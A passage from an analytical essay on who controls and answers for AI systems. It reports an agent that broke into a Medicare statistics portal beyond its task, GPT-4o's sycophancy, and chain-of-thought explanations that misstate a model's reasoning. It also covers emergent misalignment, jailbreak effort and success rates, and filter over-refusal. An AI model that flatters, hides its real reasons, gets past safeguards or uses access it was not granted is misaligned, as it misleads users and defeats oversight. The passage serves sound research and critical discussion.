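| Original training and reward signals | Yes | Only if it builds its own model | Only indirectly, through feedback |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, if the developer publishes the weights or offers fine-tuning as a service | No |
| Standing instructions | Yes | Yes, for its own service | Sometimes, as personal preferences |
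| Temperature | Yes | Often | Rarely |
| Tools | Decides what the model can work with | Decides what to connect | Can sometimes switch tools on or off |
| Use of the output | In its own products | Yes | Yes, unless the deployer has decided it |

The claim that humans cannot configure the system can therefore be true of a hospital that rents a finished model, and even more so of its patients, but it is false of the developer. Trade secrecy can be an obstacle even when the technology is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes risk scores that judges in several American states used for sentencing and parole. A 2016 investigation showed that the judges did not fully understand how the software calculated the scores, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. A company can keep a simple formula secret as easily as a neural network,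 and SCHUFA also cited trade secrecy.

Most ChatGPT users have little individual influence on it, but as a group they unintentionally changed the model's behaviour shortly before OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In that post, the company said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that a single default could not suit them all.

### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, which is dangerous because many people ask ChatGPT for personal advice.

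OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately, including changes to make better use of feedback, the model's memory of its users and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

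Two changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose an honest answer gets 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for popularity, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. Two teams each add a signal that measures popularity and give it 20 per cent of the total weight, with the rest going to quality. If each team tests its change alone, the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. With both changes, popularity counts for 40 per cent, and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64.

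OpenAI's tests before the release did not reveal the problem. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. The company relied on the test results and later called this the wrong decision. It had trained the model to please users, so approval from another group of users was weak evidence that the model gave good advice.

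By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the standing instructions that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could still configure the model, and it could undo the change completely because it had kept the old weights, but it had failed to predict the effect of its own settings.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report testing the effect of removing each change separately. Fortune (2025) reported another possible cause, the standing instructions. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have obtained the versions from before and after the rollback and to have found differences that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had rewritten the instructions as an emergency measure, so the versions would have differed even if the old one had not caused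 the problem.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune that the company had deployed a model with "different goals than they want for it". OpenAI had rewarded answers that users liked, and the model produced more of them, so the evidence can be explained without assuming that the model had goals of its own. The mistake was in how people had chosen and weighted the rewards.

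### When narrow training has broad effects

Whereas OpenAI changed many things at once, Jan Betley and colleagues changed only one in an experiment first reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with answers that contained security holes. According to a Nature Asia press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to programming, suggesting, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

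The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. The 20 per cent figure applies to questions they had selected, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would have got such an answer. But nobody had trained the model to say anything about humans and AI.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect with other kinds of training data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank. Models trained on correct advice did not behave like this. Subtle errors produced a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones, which makes the problem harder to catch by skimming the training data. The effect appeared when a quarter of the health examples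 were wrong, but for code it took three-quarters.

To find out why this happens, Wang and colleagues looked at the model's activations, the numbers that its units produce while it processes a text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many "features", only a few of which are active at any time. Among 2.1 million features, they looked for those that had become more active after the harmful fine-tuning. The most important one responded to the speech of morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o led to misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers.

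Some researchers suggest that the model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, because strengthening them makes the bad advice more likely. These characters also behave badly on other subjects, so the model does too. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the fine-tuning may also damage the model's ability to keep different characters apart.

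Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that a model fine-tuned on harmful data switches to an evil character. They took the model before fine-tuning and measured how close its activations for a test question were to its activations for the harmful training data. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to closer questions, with an average correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. When they changed the format of the training examples but kept the content the same, for instance by turning advice into code, the effect fell by about half on average.

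That correlation probably makes prediction look easier than it is, because Li and colleagues averaged the answers over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer of the network where the relationship was strongest. A developer could still use their result to decide which subjects to test first. The result doesn't rule out the persona account, because a character could be more active on some subjects than on others.

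How much fine-tuning changes a model also depends on the model. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), the average change ranged from 0.001 for one model to 0.565 for another. Model size made no clear difference. The researchers ran each combination only once, and the worst-affected model had also become less capable, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes.

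The usual test also missed an effect of fine-tuning. Averaged across the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code had no measurable effect on answers to the eight questions that most studies use, but it increased discrimination by 0.18 on the broader test. A deployer who used only the eight questions would have concluded that the fine-tuning was safe.

It is also unclear how easily a developer can repair the damage. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a model they had trained on insecure code and trained it on fewer than 150 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports an equally quick recovery in other experiments, but most of it depended on the length of the responses in the training data. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. This suggests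 that a repair may depend on seemingly unimportant details of the data, though it doesn't refute the OpenAI result. Prevention isn't simple either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule and found no clear way to reduce the broad misalignment while teaching the narrow task equally well.

### Do the system's explanations help?

A loan officer who can't change a language model could at least ask it why it recommends a refusal. If the explanation were accurate, she could challenge a bad reason or report it to someone who can change the settings. Many models also write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call either kind of explanation faithful if it correctly describes what led to the model's answer.

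Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a simple example of an unfaithful explanation in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. When researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found it partly relied on something like a lookup table for adding numbers near 36 to numbers near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one. Its training text contains many descriptions of that method, and the model could produce one without having used the method itself.

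A common test of faithfulness is to put a hint in a question and see whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 models with published weights and looked at the cases where a hint had changed the answer. The least faithful model acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of these cases and the most faithful in 89.9 per cent. In an earlier test of this kind, the figures were about 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

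These percentages are less precise than they look. When Young classified the same 10,276 responses in three ways, the overall results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. An explanation that omits a hint also isn't always misleading. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites work suggesting that a model may leave out an influence because it has limited room to write, which makes the explanation incomplete but not necessarily false.

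Users of a decision support system may see even less. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning of Young's models included an acknowledgement of the hint about 87.5 per cent of the time, but their final answers included one only 28.6 per cent of the time. Young takes this to mean that the models suppress the information, but final answers are also shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. A doctor who reads only the final answer will usually not learn of the hint.

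Written reasoning is more informative when the model can't solve the problem without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful in such cases, but also that models sometimes keep writing long after settling on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise links the role of written reasoning to the difficulty of the task. If this holds for loan decisions, the explanation of a routine refusal may be less trustworthy than that of a complicated one, even though the routine refusal looks easier to explain.

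The officer can test an explanation without access to the model's weights. Suppose the model recommends a refusal, and its explanation is that the applicant has been in her job for only eight months. If the officer changes this to eight years and the model still recommends a refusal, either the time in the job wasn't the real reason or another reason was sufficient by itself. The officer can also change something the explanation never mentioned, such as the applicant's address. If the recommendation changes, the explanation left out something important. At a high temperature, the officer would have to repeat each test several times, because the recommendation might have changed by chance.

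Few loan officers have time to do this for every applicant, but a bank could do it for a sample before it buys the system. Developers of such systems don't always take the problem seriously. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chain-of-thought reasoning and found that 217 relied on it as a true account of how the model works. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did.

### Reading and adjusting the network itself

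Interpretability researchers try to read a model's calculation directly instead of relying on what the model writes about it. Two examples are the tracing of Claude's addition and the toxic persona feature. Individual weights still have no readable meaning, but researchers can now interpret some of the patterns the weights produce together. Grumbach and colleagues don't account for this when they write "almost impossible".

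These patterns can reveal a problem earlier than ordinary tests do. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, although the model still gave no misaligned answers in their evaluation. A developer who monitored the feature could stop the training and inspect the data. But the researchers knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and the fine-tuning they studied was short. They warn that an unknown problem may be harder to find after longer training.

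Researchers can also use features as a new kind of setting. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) strengthened individual features in four models with published weights and got misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They also adjusted features in misaligned models, which brought the rate of misaligned answers almost back to normal.

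This setting is much cruder than a weight in the bank's formula. Wang and colleagues turned features up as far as they could while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10 per cent, which is too high for any bank's software. An adjustment that works in one case can also backfire in another. Li and colleagues fine-tuned one model on insecure code and identified the pattern of activations associated with its misalignment. When they removed this pattern from a copy of the same model that they had trained on bad medical advice, the copy's answers got worse.

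Only someone with access to the model's activations can use these methods. That includes the developer and, if the weights are public, a deployer with the necessary expertise. A hospital that sends questions to a model over the internet has no such access, so progress in interpretability may widen the gap between what developers and deployers can do.

### Who is responsible for an unpredictable system?

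In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that complex computer systems create a "responsibility gap". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, the less people can control or intervene in what a system does, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. This follows because, on most theories of moral responsibility, people are usually to blame for a harm only if they helped to cause it, could have known that it might happen and were free to act differently.

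The GPT-4o update leaves little of a responsibility gap, since OpenAI caused the flattery, had a written policy against it and released the model even though some of its testers had doubts. Betley and colleagues' discovery is a better example for Matthias, because a company that fine-tuned a model on careless code before 2025 could hardly have expected it to recommend enslaving humanity.

But this excuse no longer holds once the risk is known. The encyclopedia describes a programmer who released one of the early computer worms, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and was surprised by how fast it spread. People could reasonably disagree at the time about whether he had been negligent, but nobody would accept the same excuse today. Similarly, a developer who now fine-tunes a model on unchecked data may not know what will go wrong, but does know that the model might go wrong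 in ways unrelated to the data.

This suggests a reply to Matthias. A hospital may be unable to predict an individual recommendation, but it can know that the system is unpredictable and decide whether to use it, for which patients and with what safeguards. If it uses the system, it is responsible for taking that risk. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024) similarly write in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* that "using technology is never free of responsibility".

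An organization can be responsible for a risk without being to blame for every harm that results from it. If a hospital tests a sepsis alert on thousands of past patients and monitors it closely, but a patient still dies because of an error nobody could have foreseen, the hospital may owe the family compensation but has not necessarily done anything wrong. The reply therefore closes the gap for reckless decisions to deploy a system, but only partly for careful ones.

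Responsibility is also hard to assign when several people have each contributed a little to the harm, even if the system does not learn and people can read its calculations. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients, which contributed to three deaths. Investigators found software errors, poor testing, a badly designed interface and overconfidence in the software, and concluded that it was hard to blame any one person.

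Bellenguez and colleagues describe a more ordinary version of the problem. A company asks analysts for software that plans the shortest delivery routes. The analysts deliver it, but the new routes leave drivers no time for a break. The managers assume the analysts have considered such things, while the analysts assume the managers will adjust the routes. Either group could have prevented the problem, since the objective was a single readable setting.

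The argument from deployment applies least to people whose employers require them to use the system. A doctor who didn't choose the software, can't change its settings and has two minutes per patient only partly meets the conditions for blame. She is still the easiest person to identify after something goes wrong, as the operator of the Uber test car was.

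## Workarounds of safety rules in ChatGPT and similar models

Developers also set safety rules, which limit what a language model may say or do. Poszler and Lange end their passage on autonomy by claiming that workarounds can get ChatGPT to break its rules. A workaround, often called a jailbreak, is text a user types to make a model do what its developer has tried to prevent. Such workarounds exist for ChatGPT and its competitors. But Poszler and Lange take the claim from Krügel and colleagues, who were not writing about machine autonomy and whose remark probably does not support any conclusion about it.

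### What Krügel and colleagues were arguing

Krügel and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave contradictory moral advice and that this advice influenced people. One remedy they discuss is to design chatbots that decline any question requiring a moral stance, or at least give arguments on both sides with a caveat. They see limits to this, because ChatGPT may fail to recognise an everyday dilemma, and a naive user wouldn't notice the failure. They add that there are "even workarounds" for the rules, and conclude that users take a risk if they leave the problem to chatbots and programmers. They prefer a second remedy, teaching users about the limitations of chatbots.

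They cite two sources for the workarounds. One is an article by James Vincent in *The Verge*, published the day after ChatGPT's release, whose headline calls the chatbot "still easily tricked". The other is an archive of ChatGPT's failures that Ali Borji compiled in February 2023. Both date from ChatGPT's first three months, so they provide little evidence of how well current models follow their rules.

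In an earlier version of the paper, *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) called rules against answering certain questions "a questionable remedy", and their only reason was that ChatGPT could be brought to break them. They later added a better argument, that the chatbot may not recognise a dilemma. Someone who sincerely wants to know whether to report a colleague's mistake has no reason to look for a workaround unless the chatbot refuses to answer. If it doesn't recognise her question as a moral one, she gets one-sided advice without using a workaround.

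### How developers install safety rules

Developers put rules into a model mainly by training it. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm and to steer people who mention it towards help. For GPT-5 it added safe completions, which train the model to be as helpful as it can within the limits. The model may give a partial or general answer where an older one would have refused outright.

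Developers and deployers can also write rules into the model's standing instructions. A hospital might instruct its chatbot never to recommend a dose, for example, but models don't always follow such rules.

A filter is a program, separate from the model, that checks the user's request, the model's answer or both, and can block them whatever the model does. OpenAI's filters block answers that go against the model's safety training. Anthropic describes filters for its model Claude Fable 5 that sort requests about computer security into four groups: prohibited (such as writing ransomware), high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign (such as installing security updates). Dual-use requests can serve attackers or defenders. A request for help breaking into a company's network is high risk, although security professionals do this every day with the company's permission. The request usually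 doesn't show who is asking or whether they have permission, so Anthropic blocks all high-risk dual-use requests until it has a better way to restrict access to people it can trust.

People enforce some of the rules. When OpenAI detects a user who is planning to harm others, it sends the conversation to a small team of reviewers, who can ban the account and may contact the police if the threat is imminent.

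The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this combination of safeguards defence in depth. One safeguard may catch what another misses. If three safeguards each miss a tenth of harmful requests and their misses are unrelated, only one request in a thousand gets past all three. But if a request that gets past one safeguard also gets past the others, as many as one in ten could get through. The real figure lies in between, and a developer can't calculate it from separate tests of each safeguard.

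### Why trained rules fail

Developers train models both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Kumari writes in *Explained*, a newspaper guide to the subject, that a workaround exploits the gap between these two objectives. In 2023 Alexander Wei and colleagues called this problem "competing objectives". They also named a second problem, "mismatched generalisation", which arises when a model has abilities that its safety training doesn't cover.

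A model's objectives can conflict even when nobody is trying to get around its safety rules. Suppose a bank tells its chatbot to be as helpful as possible to applicants and never to reveal how it calculates their scores. An applicant asks what she should change before she applies again. A helpful answer would mention her missed payments, which would reveal part of the calculation. Neither instruction is wrong, but the bank hasn't said which takes priority here, so the model's answer will depend on what it learned from other cases.

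The second problem is that a language model learns its safety rules from examples. No user can persuade the pharmacy program to drop a warning, but the program also has no warning for a pair of drugs that nobody entered. A language model can extend its rules to cases its developer never listed, which is why developers can use it for open-ended conversation. But it relies on resemblance to its training examples, and some requests resemble none of them closely, so the model may not apply its rules to them. Filters trained the same way have the same weakness.

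The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found little evidence that more capable models apply their safety rules more reliably. It compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attack in a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097). The institute attributes the strength of a model's safeguards mostly to how much effort its developer has put into building and testing them.

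### How hard the rules are to break

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests safeguards by having experts pose as attackers. The experts look for a universal workaround, which works across a range of forbidden requests and gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. By the end of 2025, the institute had found one for every system it had tested. In spring 2026, it tested GPT-5.5 with malicious requests about computer security, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the result.

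In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit organisation FAR.AI describes a toolkit that automatically combines known kinds of attack and tries them on a model, using several hundred thousand prompts in all. FAR.AI calls a workaround universal if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons, and estimates how much an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find a universal workaround.

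| Tester and system | Requests | Effort needed for a universal workaround |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, earlier of two models | Misuse of biology | 10 minutes |
| UK AI Security Institute, model released six months later | Misuse of biology | Over 7 hours |
| UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5, as reported by The Decoder | Computer security | 6 hours |
| FAR.AI, Grok 4.5 | Every domain tested | $58 |
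| FAR.AI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not specified | Under $300 |
| FAR.AI, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Every domain tested | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

The best-known sign of progress, the rise from ten minutes to seven hours, compares only two models. The testers broke the first with an already public method but had to invent a new one for the second, so part of the difference may reflect which methods were in circulation at the time. The institute also chose biology, one of the best-defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, gives five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute even found that a model answered some forbidden requests without any workaround.

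FAR.AI found no workaround for two models, but the institute succeeded with every system. These results don't contradict each other, because the institute's experts adapt to what they see, while the toolkit mostly recombines known attacks. FAR.AI says that an expert could do better, and that for some models expertise increased the number of universal workarounds tenfold. FAR.AI also held back some attacks. The $14,000 is therefore the cost of one search method, and a skilled attacker might spend much less.

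The effort also matters less than it seems, because an attacker has to make it only once. If somebody spends seven hours finding a universal workaround and publishes it, the next person needs only a few minutes to use it. Finding one may also become faster, since the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method for doing so in February 2026, even for the best-defended systems.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a workaround, but that researchers who find one have no safe and reliable way to report it. Gleave is the head of FAR.AI. Anthropic has since opened a programme for reporting workarounds related to computer security in Claude Fable 5. Reporting helps less for a model with published weights, because people already have copies that the developer can't change. They can also switch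 off the filters and cheaply undo the refusal training.

Other tests measure how often attacks succeed. MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks, tested 39 models, and none was as safe under attack as in ordinary use. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that attackers who get ten attempts succeed about half the time. The figure concerns prompt injection, where an outsider slips instructions into material that the model reads. If the ten attempts were independent, each would succeed with a probability *p* that satisfies

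1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup> = 0.5

which gives *p* ≈ 0.067. The same safeguard could therefore be described as stopping 93 per cent of attacks or as failing half the time. A published success rate means little unless it comes with the number of attempts.

The *International AI Safety Report* found in November 2025 that success rates for prompt injection were falling, although sophisticated attackers remained a problem. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the 2026 edition similarly found that many safeguards are improving but still fallible. Safeguards have clearly become harder to break on the best-defended models and subjects, but this is much less clear for the average model or for subjects that developers consider less dangerous.

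### What the tests leave out

Nearly all these measurements concern weapons and cyberattacks, and very few people who ask a chatbot for advice want help with either. The tests don't measure how well a model keeps to a rule against taking sides in a moral dilemma. Such a rule is probably easier to get around, because protection is weaker outside the most dangerous subjects, but getting around it would also do less harm.

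Two proposals for rating workarounds take account of harm. One is Anthropic's draft scale for computer security, which starts with how much a workaround adds to the tools already available to an attacker. It then considers how many tasks the workaround helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A workaround that gives an attacker nothing new gets the lowest rating. Anthropic's example is a model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A workaround that led a model to the flaw would have been serious just before that date, but the same workaround would score zero today because every security scanner finds the flaw.

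In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, published a similar scheme that scores four components from 0 to 3. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scheme before then.

Neither scheme was designed for advice or would suit it well. Somebody who gets ChatGPT to recommend pushing the stranger off the bridge learns nothing that a friend or a philosophy book couldn't have told her, so the workaround would score zero for new capability. But Krügel and colleagues were worried about influence, and advice can influence a person without containing anything new.

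### Requests refused by mistake

Safety rules inconvenience ordinary users. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls these extra refusals a "safety margin" and made the margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. A system administrator who asks for help with a routine task may be refused because the request looks a little like an attack.

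Because harmful requests are rare, a stricter filter can wrongly refuse many harmless ones. If 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, a filter that blocks 90 per cent of these and 1 per cent of the harmless ones stops 90 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so about eleven of every twelve refusals are mistakes. If the developer makes the filter stricter, so that it blocks 99 per cent of harmful requests and 3 per cent of harmless ones, it stops nine more harmful requests and 1,998 more harmless ones. That may be a good trade if the nine requests are for help with a biological weapon, but it would be a bad one for most questions about medicine or money.

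*FORTRESS* (2025) pairs each of 500 expert-written harmful requests with a similar harmless one, to measure both the risk in a model's answers and how often it refuses harmless requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) had a low average risk score of 14 out of 100, but it refused more of the harmless requests than any other model tested. A developer that reported only the risk score would make the model seem better than most of its users would find it.

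The UK AI Security Institute notes that a subject is easier to protect if it has few harmless uses. Advice has many. A nurse, a worried parent and somebody in despair may all use the same words to ask how much of a painkiller is dangerous. A strict rule withholds information from all three, leaving the nurse and the parent less informed when they make decisions. Safe completions are meant to soften this by letting a model explain that an overdose is dangerous and what to do about one, without giving details that would help someone take one.

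### When the rules weaken in long conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can fail even without a deliberate workaround. They work more reliably in short exchanges, and in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a crisis line when they first mention suicide, but after many messages give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI also admitted that its filters had let through content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was.

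Changes in a chatbot's answers over a very long conversation matter more than workarounds for people who want advice, because the people most likely to have such conversations include those who are lonely or in distress. They aren't trying to get around the safety rules, and they may be in no state to notice that the answers have changed.

Longer conversations would be more likely to contain a failure even if the rules didn't weaken. If each reply has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking a rule, the chance of at least one bad reply is 2 per cent in a conversation with 20 replies and 18 per cent in one with 200. According to OpenAI, the chance for each reply also rises as the conversation goes on. To separate the two effects, a test would have to report the failure rate per reply at different conversation lengths.

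OpenAI reports in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that its latest models kept "over 95% reliability" in long conversations selected because they were likely to go wrong. It doesn't say whether this figure is per reply or per conversation, which makes a large difference when conversations are long. Because OpenAI chose difficult conversations, the failure rate in ordinary use is probably much lower.

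The same post estimates that 0.15 per cent of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That would be 750,000 of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported in the spring, so even a low failure rate could affect many of them.

OpenAI reports large improvements from an update to GPT-5. The first two columns of figures in the table come from an automated evaluation of more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each subject. The last column gives the estimated reduction in unwanted answers in real use.

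| Subject | Acceptable answers before | Acceptable answers after | Fall in unwanted answers in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | about 80% |

For psychosis and mania, unwanted answers fell from 73 to 8 per cent in the automated evaluation, a reduction of 89 per cent, compared with 65 per cent in real use. The evaluation contains harder cases, so the two reductions need not agree, but the figure from real use is the better guide to what users experience. An answer counts as "acceptable" if it fits OpenAI's own guidelines. When the company asked clinicians to judge answers, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

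A long conversation can go wrong even if the model's safeguards don't weaken, because a harmless-looking question may mean something different in light of what the person wrote an hour earlier or in another conversation the week before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that a separate model writes and that ChatGPT can consult for a limited time. In simulated high-risk long conversations, the company's latest changes improved safe responses by 50 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm but by only 16 per cent in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so these figures don't show how often ChatGPT now responds safely. A 50 per cent improvement could be a rise from 20 to 30 per cent or from 60 to 90.

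OpenAI calls the problem a long-term challenge, and its work on context so far covers only self-harm and harm to others. That work does not protect someone who spends weeks asking ChatGPT whether to leave a marriage or put her savings into a friend's business. If the chatbot starts with arguments on both sides and gradually shifts toward whatever she seems to want, filters are unlikely to flag the shift, because each answer looks harmless by itself.

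### Is a workaround a sign of autonomy?

Poszler and Lange's definition of machine autonomy excludes acting on direct human instruction. A workaround is such an instruction, so the definition counts against using workarounds as evidence of autonomy. When a workaround succeeds, the model follows the user's instruction over the developer's training, and some control over the answer passes from the developer to the user.

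One way to check whether a user's input caused a model to break its safety rules is to change the input and keep the system the same. If the model then follows its rules, the original input explains the violation. Tests of safeguards depend on this difference in behavior. Experts need six hours to get forbidden answers out of GPT-5.5 only because it normally refuses to give them.

Settling a conflict between instructions is not enough to make a model autonomous. If it were, a spam filter with two rules would be autonomous, and the word would no longer distinguish the systems worth worrying about. A defender of the inference could reply that the model's choice is a decision of its own, like that of a clerk who lets a customer talk him into breaking the bank's rules. But the bank's scoring formula also settles conflicts, for example when an applicant has a long employment record and several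 missed payments, and nobody calls it autonomous for that reason. The language model settles them in a far more complicated way, and its developer can't fully predict the result, which is the problem of configuration again.

Developers cannot make safety rules hold every time. The claim that humans "can no longer control" these systems is partly true of developers, if that is what it means. Developers can still fix a workaround, add a filter, ban an account or withdraw the model. If they have published the model's weights, however, these measures do not affect copies that other people hold. A person still decides what each copy is used for, but it may be someone the developer would never have chosen.

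The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relation between a model's capability and its resistance to workarounds, and the best-defended models it tested have become harder to break. If workarounds were a symptom of growing autonomy, we might instead expect them to get easier as models become more capable. This evidence is only indirect, since capability isn't the same as autonomy, but it fits the view that the strength of the rules depends on the work people put into them.

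Long conversations are a harder case because the model departs from its rules even though the developer has tried to prevent this and the user hasn't asked for it. In a limited sense, the model does so without instruction. But a driver also loses some control when a car's brakes overheat on a long descent, and this doesn't make the car more autonomous. OpenAI's description likewise suggests a safeguard that becomes less reliable with use, and gives no sign that the model is pursuing a goal of its own.

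Workarounds and long conversations show that a developer's rules don't guarantee the advice a user gets. A hospital can prevent a chatbot from ordering drugs by not connecting it to the ordering system, but it has no equally reliable way to prevent the chatbot from recommending the wrong drug. The recommendation is only text, so someone or something has to recognise that it is wrong, and a trained model used for this check will sometimes miss the error.

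Krügel and colleagues were therefore right that users shouldn't leave the problem to programmers, and the weakening of safety rules in long conversations is better evidence for this than the workarounds they cited. Autonomy makes workarounds more dangerous. If someone gets around the rules of a system that only advises, a doctor can still reject the bad recommendation, but a system that can also place orders by itself can send the drug to the ward without a doctor's review.

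## Systems that exceed their instructions without being asked

In 2026 several organisations reported AI systems that went beyond their instructions without being asked. This is more direct evidence of a loss of control than cases where a user types a workaround to make a model break its rules. All of these systems were agents, so it matters how an advisory system changes when somebody gives it tools.

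### From adviser to agent

A language model by itself only produces text. A developer or deployer turns it into an agent by connecting it to software that treats some of this text as commands. For example, if the model writes a command to open a web page, the software opens the page and passes its contents back to the model, which then writes its next command. This continues until the model produces text saying the task is finished.

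A command, unlike advice, takes effect as soon as the software runs it. The user may see only the final report, not the hundred steps before it. Zack Korman, the head of an AI security company, says in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that an agent is unlikely to commit a crime in the background while someone chats with it. He thinks the risk "goes up dramatically" when someone gives the agent a long, difficult task and walks away.

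Checking each step separately is not enough for long tasks. For example, a bank's agent might read an applicant's public profile, then her former employer's staff list, and then a colleague's posts about her illness. Each step might pass its own check, although the bank would never have approved an investigation of her health.

An agent can also do harm when its user wants nothing more than information.

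### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in Australia tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. This account comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records.

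Nobody noticed the breach when it happened. OpenAI discovered it while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, and had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days after it occurred. The company took another 29 days to email the agency responsible, using an address meant for tips from the public, and staff found the message almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, and the public learned of the breach on 24 September. The breach therefore went undetected for up to 54 of the 97 days before it became public. For the other six weeks, people knew about it but were slow to pass the information on.

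Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its models "attempted to look up answers" and took actions the company did not intend. In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, the agent did its damage while gathering information, the stage at which automation seems to interfere least with a person's decision.

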